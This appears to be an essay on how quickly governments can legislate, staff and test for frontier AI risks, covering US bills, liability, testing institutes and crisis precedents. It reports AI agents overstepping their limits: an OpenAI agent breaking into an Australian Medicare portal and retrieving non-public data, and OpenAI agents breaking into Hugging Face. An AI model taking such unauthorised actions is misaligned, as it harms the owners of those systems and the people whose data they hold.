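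The permanent version of that requirement was not finished before the presidency ended. Commerce proposed a reporting rule in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and the department abandoned the rule. The rule was still unfinished after 15 months, even though Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have required only about five companies to send one email every few months, and none of the companies objected to the basic idea. Presidents can impose such requirements without Congress, so their successors can also drop them that way.

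Old laws can also fit new problems badly. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, promoting a bill to require shutdown mechanisms, says the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models because of their hacking abilities. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes a similar case in Europe, where the Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act in January 2026 after sexualised images made with its AI tool Grok appeared on the platform. A specific ban on AI systems that generate such images without consent took effect on 2 December, more than ten months later.

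### The bills in Congress in late 2026

As of early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the three serious bills on frontier AI before it. The oldest began as the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published on 4 June. Its core became the FRONTIER Act, announced on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The LessWrong forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* calls those seven weeks fast for Congress on any subject.

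The drafters had plenty of earlier legislation to build on. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the June draft with SB 53 and the RAISE Act and finds only a few notable differences in how they define developers, catastrophic risks and incidents. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft also incorporated older bills, including one to give a firm legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body.

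Progress slowed after that. Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September. After the Hugging Face incident, he also wanted it to include language on containing models (Kelley 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). As of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators expected no movement on a kill-switch bill, a ban on superintelligence or a third safety bill (Stanciuc 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

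Two stronger bills followed. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a full discussion draft on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with a revised FRONTIER Act that Trahan now sponsors without Obernolte. All three would put a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

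| Bill | Who tests models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Government safety standards, with possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three but say that its biggest problem is delay. The Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. At the doubled rate of progress that METR estimated for Anthropic, those 18 months would bring as much progress as three years at the old rate. The delay is there because writing the standards and hiring the evaluators would take time.

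Congress would first have to pass the SAFE AI Act. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will need to reintroduce the bill. If it became law by July 2027, which would be quick, most of it would take effect in January 2029.

The FRONTIER Act has a different timetable problem, because its assessments depend on rules that have yet to be written. The July version would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days for each of three sets of rules (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). One set would govern how the government licenses the independent organisations that assess the largest developers, and nobody can apply for a licence until those rules exist. Assuming that licensing takes six months and a first assessment takes another three, the system would be working 15 months after passage if the rules arrived on time.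 It would take 57 months if the rules took four years, the average that the Government Accountability Office found.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected to the July bill because the group expected the market for independent assessment to take years to set up, while the bill would have barred new state rules on the same risks immediately. In the meantime, there could have been less oversight than before. The revised bill largely meets the objection, since it leaves stronger state laws in place.

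The White House has meanwhile acted without Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, which gives them about four weeks. The July version of the FRONTIER Act allowed far more time than that just to write the rules on independent assessors. The White House's demand has no statute behind it, so it could be as short-lived as Biden's reporting rule.

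### Moving the work before or after passage

A legislature can pass a law sooner if it leaves the hard definitions to an agency. This moves the work to after passage, and the agency can revise the result without another vote. Winter and Bullock recommend this for the definition of a frontier model, which goes out of date quickly. They admit that agencies are less accountable than legislatures and suggest limiting what Congress delegates. Congress would also need to delegate this power explicitly, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

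How the delegation is worded matters a great deal. The July version of the FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explains that the Under Secretary could increase this threshold by rule. The summary mentions no power to lower it. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability keeps falling to about a third each year, as in the estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite, a developer could match today's threshold model in two years with

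10²⁶ × (1/3)² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations

which is well below the limit. The agency could relieve companies that no longer needed watching, but to cover this new model it would have to go back to Congress.

The European Commission can raise or lower the EU AI Act's computing threshold, but the Parliament or the member states have at least three months to object. Other parts of the Act are fixed. Winter and Bullock give the example that its duties attach to models rather than to the companies that make them. This leaves it unclear when a modified model counts as a new one, which the Commission can't settle by changing the threshold.

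A second approach is for legislators to grant a power now that officials may use only under set conditions. Legislators then debate the power before an emergency, and during one, officials need only show that the conditions are met. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development or use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and require a written finding, and each renewal would require a new one. Developers could ask for a rapid hearing and then go to court. An independent assessor who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Secretary.

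This shortens the legal part of the response from years to days, but only if somebody notices the danger. The Secretary would depend on assessors who might not yet have licences and on incident reports from developers. The bill also made these orders the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had passed without the necessary staff in place, it might have ruled out improvised measures, such as using export law against Anthropic's models, before its own system worked.

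Whole sets of rules can also be conditional. Winter and Bullock suggest rules that take effect only when a specified trigger occurs, such as a model reaching a dangerous level of ability. This allows preparation in advance without imposing costs on companies until the trigger occurs. But the trigger has to be measurable, because a company facing expensive duties will dispute a vague test. The EU's abandoned plan to tie the high-risk duties to the availability of standards relied on a trigger of this kind.

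Review clauses leave more of the work until later. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". The recommendations give the legislature a regular occasion to act and a draft to work from, but it must still pass any change and isn't obliged to do so. An expiry date puts more pressure on legislators, because they have to vote if they want to keep a rule. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws for three years, according to the title of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the July bill had no such limit. Expiry dates suit restrictions that may turn out to be mistaken, but they suit inspection systems less well because experts may not want to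 join an agency that could close in three years.

### Liability and insurance

Under existing liability law, an injured person can already sue an AI developer, and courts can order companies to pay for harm caused by carelessness or defective products. But it takes time to find out how these old principles apply to AI. Courts can decide only the cases that come before them, so someone must be harmed, sue and persist to a judgment, and usually to an appeal, before other courts have a ruling to follow.

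Many lawsuits end before a verdict or an appeal. In February 2024, a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued that October, and a judge let most of the case proceed in May 2025. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, almost two years after the death. The case had produced a useful preliminary ruling, but no verdict or appeal. Settling may well be right for a family, but it leaves the law unclear for everyone else.

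Legislatures can clarify liability in advance, at their own pace. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed two liability directives. In 2025 it withdrew the one written specifically for AI. The other updates the EU's rules on defective products to cover software, including AI. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, more than four years after the proposal, and the first important judgments under it will take years more.

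Companies that expect to lose in court may become more careful long before any judgment. This is the best argument for including liability in an early law, as the SAFE AI Act draft does for unintended actions that models take against third parties. Liability deters less when nobody knows what the standard is. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's proposed federal framework on this ground, because the proposal relies on liability for severe harms but states it as a single principle and leaves the workable standard to others.

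Insurance could turn uncertain future liability into a present cost, because an insurer charges careless clients more. To do that, it needs to know how often things go wrong. If claims arrive independently, a traditional actuarial rule gives the number needed to estimate their frequency to within a fraction k, with 90% probability:

n = (1.645 / k)²

Keeping the error to at most 5% requires about 1,082 claims. An insurer that saw 50 comparable claims a year would need almost 22 years to collect them. Accepting an error of 20% cuts the number to 68, which would take about 16 months. But developers replace their leading models within months, so the early claims may concern products that no longer exist. The method fails for catastrophes, since nobody can wait for even 68 of them.

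LawAI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* argues that insurers will need new methods for estimating AI risks. It recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI, strict liability for some harms (the victim need not prove carelessness), and larger punitive damages to address catastrophes that nobody can insure. Insurers can stop covering a risk faster than they can learn to price it. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI.

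Governments have helped start insurance before without records of past losses. When the United States opened nuclear power to private companies, insurers had almost no accidents from which to calculate a premium. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, insurers pooled money to offer $60 million of cover per plant, and the government promised up to $500 million beyond that. A similar arrangement for AI could begin as soon as Congress passed it. But if the government bears the largest losses, insurers have less reason to find out which developers are most likely to cause them.

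## How long does it take a government to build expert staff and testing?

A regulator with the legal right to test a model still has to hire specialists, get security clearance for those who will handle secrets, obtain the model, protect the company's information, build and run tests, and interpret the results.

The work in the last step is easy to underestimate. IFP, a US think tank, explains that a model's score depends partly on the software tools around it, so testers have to experiment to find out what it can do at its best. They may then have to read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning, because a model can pass by trying every possible answer or fail because a question is faulty. A tester who misses such problems could clear a dangerous model or hold back a harmless one.

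Tests also become more useful when they are repeated. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that the hacking ability of leading open models, which anyone can download, matched that of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. A government that began testing in a crisis would have only the latest figure and couldn't tell whether the gap was shrinking.

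### Hiring and clearance

The US government took 101 days on average to hire someone in fiscal year 2024, according to MeriTalk, and under a later plan, agencies are to cut this to below 80. By contrast, the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) says that specialists in the AI field normally start work one week after applying.

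Averages like these cover only the people agencies hired. The president restricted hiring in January 2025, and in the first half of that year about 134,000 employees left the US government and about 66,000 joined, according to GAO.

Security clearance can take longer than hiring. By official US figures, a new top-secret clearance took about eight months on average in early 2025. Vetting usually starts only after a candidate accepts an offer, so an agency could easily wait ten months to fill a post that requires this clearance. But much AI testing involves no state secrets, and recruits can do that work in the meantime. The British institute requires a criminal record check and basic vetting before anyone starts, and only some of its posts need a high clearance. The wait matters most for testing models on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, where testers may need classified knowledge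 to judge whether a model's answer is dangerous.

Government pay limits how many people apply. Winter and Bullock note that AI companies' pay packages can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude. The ordinary US federal pay scale topped out at about $195,000 in Washington in 2025, and IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at that level at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, the US testing centre's $15 million for 2026 would pay for at most 42 people, with nothing left for computing.

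### The British, American and European bodies

Three public bodies do most of the oversight of frontier models in Britain, the United States and the EU. The American one began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now called CAISSI.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) | European AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | November 2023, from a taskforce announced that April | November 2023 | January 2024 |
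| Staff | Over 100 technical staff | Less than a third of the British total | More than 140 planned in 2024, for all its work |
| Funding | Roughly $80–90 million a year | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan over two years | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Pay and hiring | Some exemptions from open competition; up to £162,500 for the director | Federal scale; higher pay needs special authority | Commission pay scales; pressure to balance nationalities |
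| First published test results | May 2024 | November 2024, jointly with the UK | Formal power to test only since August 2026 |
| Can it compel access to models? | No | No | Yes |

The British staff figure comes from the annual report of the science department, DSIT (2026). The funding figure is an inference from two comparisons. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives British funding as almost six times an American total of $15 million. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the American allocation, $10 million, at about an eighth of the British budget. These comparisons imply British funding of roughly $80 million to $90 million. In October 2026 the UK government promised the institute another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

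The British and American bodies each published their first test results about a year after being announced, so a first test does not take especially long. However, the British body began with five models that were already public, and the American body had British help with its first test of an unreleased model.

Their current capabilities differ more. By July 2026 the British institute had tested more than 30 models. The US centre had reported over 40 evaluations by May, according to Fortune (2026), but one model can go through several evaluations, so the two totals are not comparable. Transformer points out that the developers' own reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the US centre. This is only a rough measure of skill, because the US centre may have shared findings that the companies did not publish.

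Europe has the strongest legal position of the three and perhaps the hardest hiring problem. Winter and Bullock blame the hiring problem on bureaucratic delay and political pressure to hire from every member state. The 140 posts cover much more than frontier safety, including support for European AI companies. In 2025 the AI Office sought contractors to help with safety testing, for about €9 million.

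### Why the British institute was quick

The British government asked companies for access instead of passing a law to require it, so it could start testing while the EU was still finishing the AI Act. By 2026 it had access agreements with the major developers.

The institute also had political backing. The taskforce started with £100 million. Winter and Bullock report that both the Sunak and Starmer governments treated hiring researchers from frontier companies as a key measure of its performance. Its staff are close to ministers. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, also advised the prime minister on AI, and in September 2026 became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

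Hiring rules were a harder obstacle. British civil servants normally have to win their posts in open competition, but the law lets the Civil Service Commission make exceptions. In 2024 the institute asked for help, and the two bodies piloted "Class Approvals", which let the institute appoint a small number of people without seeking permission each time. The commission limited the types of role and required technical and behavioural interviews. It monitored the results, then allowed more appointments and offered the approach to other organisations. The pilot is a good example of compressible time because it shortened the procedure but kept the technical assessment. It can't explain the institute's first few months, which came before the pilot.

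Such appointments are temporary. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists the institute's head of testing as a 24-month appointment. Short terms may suit people who do not want a career in government, but the institute has to keep replacing experienced staff who leave.

### Access that others can withdraw

A testing institute that relies on voluntary access can lose it, as the British institute did in September 2026, when the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from it until US agencies had finished their own reviews. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Access resumed after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. That is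 a short interruption for a research programme, but it could be all the time available to test a model before release.

Only legislation could give the institute a right to see models. In a letter to a parliamentary committee that same month, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), said only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration." A British law would have limited force against a company that the US government had told to refuse access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute rely less on early access. For instance, it could help set requirements for private testing firms, which the national accreditation service could certify. They also warn against overstretching the institute's technical staff.

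The American centre, by contrast, is close to the companies, but its own government often ignores it. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. According to Transformer, the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government took the model offline, but the results had little influence on the decision.

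Money would solve part of this. IFP estimates that the centre needs $26 million a year for a minimal version of its duties and $84 million for all of them. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a House committee unanimously passed a bill that would provide $20 million, although its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. The bill would also write the centre into law, which would make it harder to abolish and might help it recruit.

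IFP seems optimistic in expecting that a finished test can run "for many years before needing major updates", so that the centre could soon move staff from building tests to running them. METR's researchers already find some capabilities hard to measure, so the centre may never be able to stop building new tests.

Governments can pay others to do some of the testing. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a test of chemistry risks that Scale AI developed with the US centre. The British institute has sought a contractor to help evaluate hacking and autonomy. Outsourcing saves hiring time, but the agency still needs staff who can judge the quality of the contractor's test.

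### Nuclear inspectors before Three Mile Island

Inspection skill can lag far behind legal power, as it did in US nuclear regulation. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and gave the Atomic Energy Commission the job of regulating them. Its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, began stationing inspectors permanently at power plants only in 1978. Some plants still had no permanent inspector in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

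The regulator had also missed a warning. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and operators misread the situation much as operators in Pennsylvania later did. The presidential commission on the accident found that the regulator collected an enormous amount of information on how plants were running but had no systematic way to search it for signs of danger.

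An urgent programme could take less than those 25 years, because for most of that time the regulator was also responsible for promoting nuclear power and had little reason to hurry. Inspector training is a better guide to how long an urgent programme would need. A new inspector at the commission takes up to two years to qualify fully. AI testers can't yet take an equivalent course because nobody has settled what it should teach.

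### Reports and whistleblowers

Davis-Besse is also a reason to start collecting information on AI before an emergency. A duty to report is easy to write into law, but officials learn only from experience which reports are routine, which need follow-up, and whom to call at night. After Chernobyl, the IAEA set up its emergency centre years after the notification treaty that the centre served. Winter and Bullock argue that agencies which start late will make worse decisions and handle companies' secrets less securely.

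Agencies also need practice at passing information to each other. IFP reports that weeks after Anthropic released Mythos, the US agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still had no access to it. Officials would have lost less time if they had already agreed who could access a restricted model and on which computers.

An agency may get little of this practice from ordinary reports. The abandoned US reporting rule would have produced perhaps 20 a year in total. Drills with invented incidents could add practice at little cost. In Britain, even the duty to report is unsettled. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, committee chair Chi Onwurah had to ask the government what reporting requirements existed for such incidents (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

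Company employees may notice a danger that their employer does not report, but the law protects only some of those who report it themselves. California's SB 53 covers disclosures about catastrophic risk by staff responsible for assessing or managing it, so an engineer on another team who found the same evidence might not qualify. Since August 2026, EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, but generally not those who report a danger that breaks no law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, would protect Americans who report a "substantial and specific" danger to a suitable agency, even if the danger breaks no law.

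Congress could pass that bill quickly, but building a reporting channel that employees trust would take longer. If only four people at a company know about a test result, an agency that carelessly repeats it in a letter to the company practically names its source. Employees will also look at what happened to earlier whistleblowers before they risk their careers. An agency can build a track record on minor cases, where a mistake does less harm.

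### Borrowing experts in an emergency

Winter and Bullock propose a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts whom the US government could call on in an emergency. They also suggest changing the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow staff from places such as universities and state governments, to include AI companies. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, favours "tours of duty", in which specialists join the government for a limited time. A Senate bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, would allow temporary fellows from outside the federal government and extend special authority to hire technical experts through 2035, according to congress.wiki.

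A reserve of experts could save months of recruitment if the government vets members when they join, keeps their clearances current and runs regular exercises for them on its own systems. A member without a clearance might wait eight months to see the classified evidence, and the emergency could be over by then.

Conflicts of interest are harder to deal with in advance. The people who know frontier models best often work for, or own shares in, the companies that build them. Onwurah raised a similar problem over Matt Clifford, who took a senior role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds AI research. She called this a clear conflict and asked whether stepping aside from particular decisions could be enough.

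In an emergency, conflicts of interest could force much of the reserve to step aside. Suppose it has 60 members, 40 of whom work for frontier developers, and one developer's model causes the alarm. That developer's employees can't judge the model impartially, while employees of its rivals might gain from a harsh verdict and would see a competitor's secrets. That leaves 20 people, unless the government lets some of the others give technical advice without a say in the decision.

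Past employment can also be a political obstacle. The administration dropped Burns, who had recently worked at Anthropic, a company then in a dispute with the Pentagon (The Daily Signal, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026).

The remaining 20 would probably be academics and staff of independent testing groups such as METR and Apollo Research. Companies would want their help in the same week, and other governments might too. Some may already be working for the agency under contract, so calling them up would add little extra help. Permanent staff would have to brief those who did come and check their work, which would at first take time away from the emergency.

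## What can a crisis, or AI itself, speed up?

In a crisis, a frightened government can sometimes get votes and signatures that it couldn't have got a month earlier. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that rapid progress on international AI rules may be possible only in a crisis. According to the paper, the United States has no reason to limit its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, China can't accept outsiders examining its models' weights and training, and smaller countries care more about access to the technology than about strict rules. A crisis would make doing nothing more harmful and, for a while, let a few officials bypass the people who normally block decisions.

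They consider this second-best to agreeing in advance, and expect it to work well only where institutions, expertise and monitoring already exist. They write that crises "accelerate the use of these mechanisms, but rarely create them from scratch". A crisis can shorten the wait for consent, but it does much less to speed up developing skills, getting equipment and building trust.

### The financial crisis of 2007–08

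Governments rescued banks quickly but were slow to regulate them. Lehman Brothers, a large American investment bank, failed on 15 September 2008. Five days later the US Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to buy bad mortgage assets. The House of Representatives rejected the bill on 29 September, and share prices plunged. The House passed a revised version on 3 October, and President Bush signed it the same day. By the end of October the Treasury had put $115 billion into eight large banks. It already had staff and daily contact with the banks, and in April two of its officials had written a memo, nicknamed "Break the Glass", on how such a rescue might work.

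| Measure | Date | Time since Lehman failed |
|---|---|---|
| US rescue law signed | October 2008 | 18 days |
| G20 leaders create the Financial Stability Board | April 2009 | 7 months |
| Dodd-Frank Act signed | July 2010 | 1 year 10 months |
| First part of Basel III published | December 2010 | 2 years 3 months |
| US agencies finish the Volcker rule | December 2013 | 5 years 3 months |
| Regulators agree on the last part of Basel III | December 2017 | 9 years 3 months |
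| The EU begins to apply most of that part | January 2025 | Over 16 years |

The Dodd-Frank Act, which overhauled American financial regulation, left about 390 rules for agencies to write. Five years later they had finished fewer than two thirds. Five agencies had to agree on a common text for the Volcker rule, which restricts banks from speculating with their own money, and they received more than 18,000 comments on it. A rule requiring companies to recover executives' bonuses after accounting errors came only in October 2022.

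Basel III is an international standard for how much capital banks must hold to absorb losses. Regulators deliberately phased in the first part over six years so that banks would not meet it by cutting their lending. The last part was slow because countries disagreed about how far banks could rely on their own risk models, and each country then had to write the agreed rules into its own law.

The rescue mostly gave money and discretion to an institution that already knew how to spend it. The reforms required defining and measuring risk, and panic did not make that easier. Even the Financial Stability Board, the quickest of the lasting changes, was a stronger version of a forum that had existed since 1999.

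Wilkinson and colleagues also attribute the quick response to every major economy suffering at once and to experts understanding how the trouble was spreading. The second reason seems to overstate how well experts understood the crisis. The Treasury asked for money to buy mortgage assets and within weeks was buying shares in banks instead, so the diagnosis was still changing after the law had passed.

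### WannaCry and COVID-19

In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It locked files in over a third of the trusts that run Britain's National Health Service. The health service cancelled appointments and lost an estimated £92 million. Private security companies led the first response together with the National Cyber Security Centre, a government body opened only the previous autumn. On the evening of the attack, an independent researcher stopped the spread by buying a web address.

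Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations still had not installed it when the attack came. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks. Other countries agreed on very little, because no international body was responsible for the problem. Wilkinson and colleagues think the attack helped clarify which targets states should leave alone in cyberspace. But they also note that UN experts had developed the relevant norms by 2015, so the attack can at most have reinforced them.

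COVID-19 was a far larger shock, with more than 7 million officially recorded deaths and a true toll of perhaps 19 to 36 million. Scientists developed vaccines quickly, helped by years of earlier research. Britain authorised one in December 2020, less than eleven months after Chinese researchers published the virus's genome. Governments were much slower to work together. They disputed the origin of the virus, competed for vaccines and often treated scientific advice as partisan. The World Health Organization could not compel them to cooperate, and its Pandemic Agreement is still not in force.

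More deaths, then, do not necessarily produce more agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues expect the best results from a crisis that has an obvious cause and hurts all the major powers equally, in a field with respected experts and an existing forum. A failure of AI systems that banks everywhere depend on might qualify. An American model that caused a disaster in China probably would not, because the two governments would argue about who was at fault. Three cases are also weak evidence for the theory, especially since the researchers chose them knowing how they had turned out.

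### Treaty texts and triggers prepared in advance

Their main proposal for treaties is to have "off-the-shelf" texts ready. States would agree beforehand on the central duties, the vocabulary and a general approach to compliance. The rest would come in modules, so that negotiators could pick the parts that fitted the crisis. Existing bodies would do as much of the enforcement as possible. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI could host the early, informal talks.

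The precedent they give is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added HFCs, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, to the Montreal Protocol. The United States, Canada and Mexico had been proposing a text since 2010. In November 2015 the parties formally decided to work towards an amendment. They adopted one eleven months later, and it entered into force in January 2019. This is decent evidence that a draft can still be useful years after it is written. But no sudden crisis was involved, and even with a draft and a well-run treaty to attach it to, it took over three years to get from the formal decision to entry into force.

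A text prepared in advance also saves only drafting time. Wilkinson and colleagues would leave the hardest questions about enforcement, cost-sharing and sovereignty for the approval stage. That makes a draft easier to write in calm times, but for a limit on frontier AI, those questions include who may inspect whose data centres. If nobody has developed the equipment for those inspections by then, the finished text would be held up until someone does.

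Wilkinson and colleagues want each country to have emergency powers that switch on automatically under predefined conditions. Officials could then demand data from companies, temporarily restrict a system and open channels to other governments, subject to the courts and strict transparency rules. States could also agree on "red lines", such as AI-enabled design of biological weapons, that would trigger a prepared response. For these powers to work, developers would need to build in ways to shut a model down or interrupt dangerous outputs. Wilkinson and colleagues ask companies to do this voluntarily because they think binding global rules on it are decades away.

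### The risks of hurried law

The vetoes that slow a law down also let lawmakers catch mistakes in it. The Treasury's first draft of the bank rescue was three pages long and would have barred courts from reviewing its decisions. After two weeks of argument, Congress produced a version with some court review, a special inspector general and an oversight panel. Even so, the law was loose enough that the government used it within months to lend to carmakers.

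Emergency powers can also outlast the emergency and grow in secret. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The government later relied on one section to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, which the public learned only in 2013. An appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law had never allowed this. The section was due to expire in 2005, but Congress kept extending it until 2020, so an expiry date is a weak safeguard if legislators don't know how officials are using the power. Officials could be more tempted to keep or expand their powers in an AI emergency, because a power to take control of a dangerous model might also let them use the model.

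Public attention to a crisis also fades. In 2018 Congress relaxed the strictest Dodd-Frank requirements for many mid-sized banks. One of them, Silicon Valley Bank, failed in 2023, and the Federal Reserve partly blamed weaker rules and supervision in its own review. Measures that take ten years to complete are the most vulnerable to fading attention, because the affected companies will still be lobbying after most voters have lost interest.

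Drafting early reduces the first two risks more than the third. Legislators can debate safeguards calmly before an emergency, but no draft will keep the public interested afterwards.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

A 2026 incident is a small test of how fast governments react when AI goes wrong. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) summarises documents released by a minister that give the dates.

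| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia notices the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has learned of it | 92 |
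| 10 November | The government announces plans for a regulator and new laws | 144 |

Ministers moved fairly fast once they knew. By 10 November, two months after the email, the government had set up a taskforce, completed a rapid review and accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It planned a regulator that could penalise companies for breaking safety rules, refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The review also suggested a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by a model they developed.

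None of these legal changes was in force by early December. The EU could already send developers its first formal requests for information that August, because it had begun work on its AI Act in 2021. Australia first had to change its law, and the government expected to legislate in 2027.

Australia was already tightening its approach to AI before the breach, so it is hard to tell how much the breach itself changed. The News International's *Australia escalates AI crackdown after OpenAI bot breaches health database* (2026) describes it as accelerating those efforts. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor, so this was hardly a crisis in the Chatham House sense. OpenAI could act sooner than parliament, apologising on 28 September and announcing stronger safeguards in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

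The early delays matter most for automatic triggers, because for 83 days the Australian government had no report that could have set one off. OpenAI then wrote to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, where the message went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. Staff first treated it as a report of an ordinary software vulnerability, and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about it only after nine days.

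Australia had well-tested procedures for cyberattacks. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, concludes that they suited malicious attacks but not a novel incident like this one. An existing institution therefore helps mainly in the kind of emergency it has practised for. The review recommends only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits. A direct contact at each developer would be quicker to arrange than a law, and could have saved most of those nine days, though not the 83 before them.

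Staffing the new regulator may take longer than creating it. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where people able to test models and investigate incidents would come from. The government intends to give the testing to its AI Safety Institute, which already exists.

### What AI can do for slow institutions

AI might shorten lead times without any crisis. Models can already draft clauses, compare laws, sort public comments and check software. They cannot ratify a treaty on a parliament's behalf or bring an election forward. If a measure takes time T, and AI can't shorten a part F of it but does everything else s times as fast, the new total is

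F + (T − F)/s

This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to estimate how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine. The total never falls below F, however fast AI becomes. The table applies the law to some of the durations given earlier, assuming that AI makes everything outside the fixed part ten times as fast.

| Measure | Usual or past time | Part AI can't shorten | Time with AI |
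|---|---|---|---|
| ISO standard | 156 weeks | 40 weeks of ballots and comment periods | 52 weeks |
| Contested US federal rule | 48 months | About 10 months of reviews and waiting periods | 14 months |
| Chernobyl conventions, from accident to adoption | 153 days | 128 days outside the drafting session | About 130 days |

The first two rows are too optimistic, because drafting a standard or rule includes a lot of bargaining. If bargaining that AI could not speed up took half of the remaining 116 weeks of work on a standard, the total would be about two years. The third row may be too pessimistic, since governments could have met sooner, even without AI.

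AI can also add to an agency's work. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. With current models, a company could send an agency thousands of different, well-argued objections. The agency could use AI to sort them, but it would still have to answer the important ones.

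### Checking software

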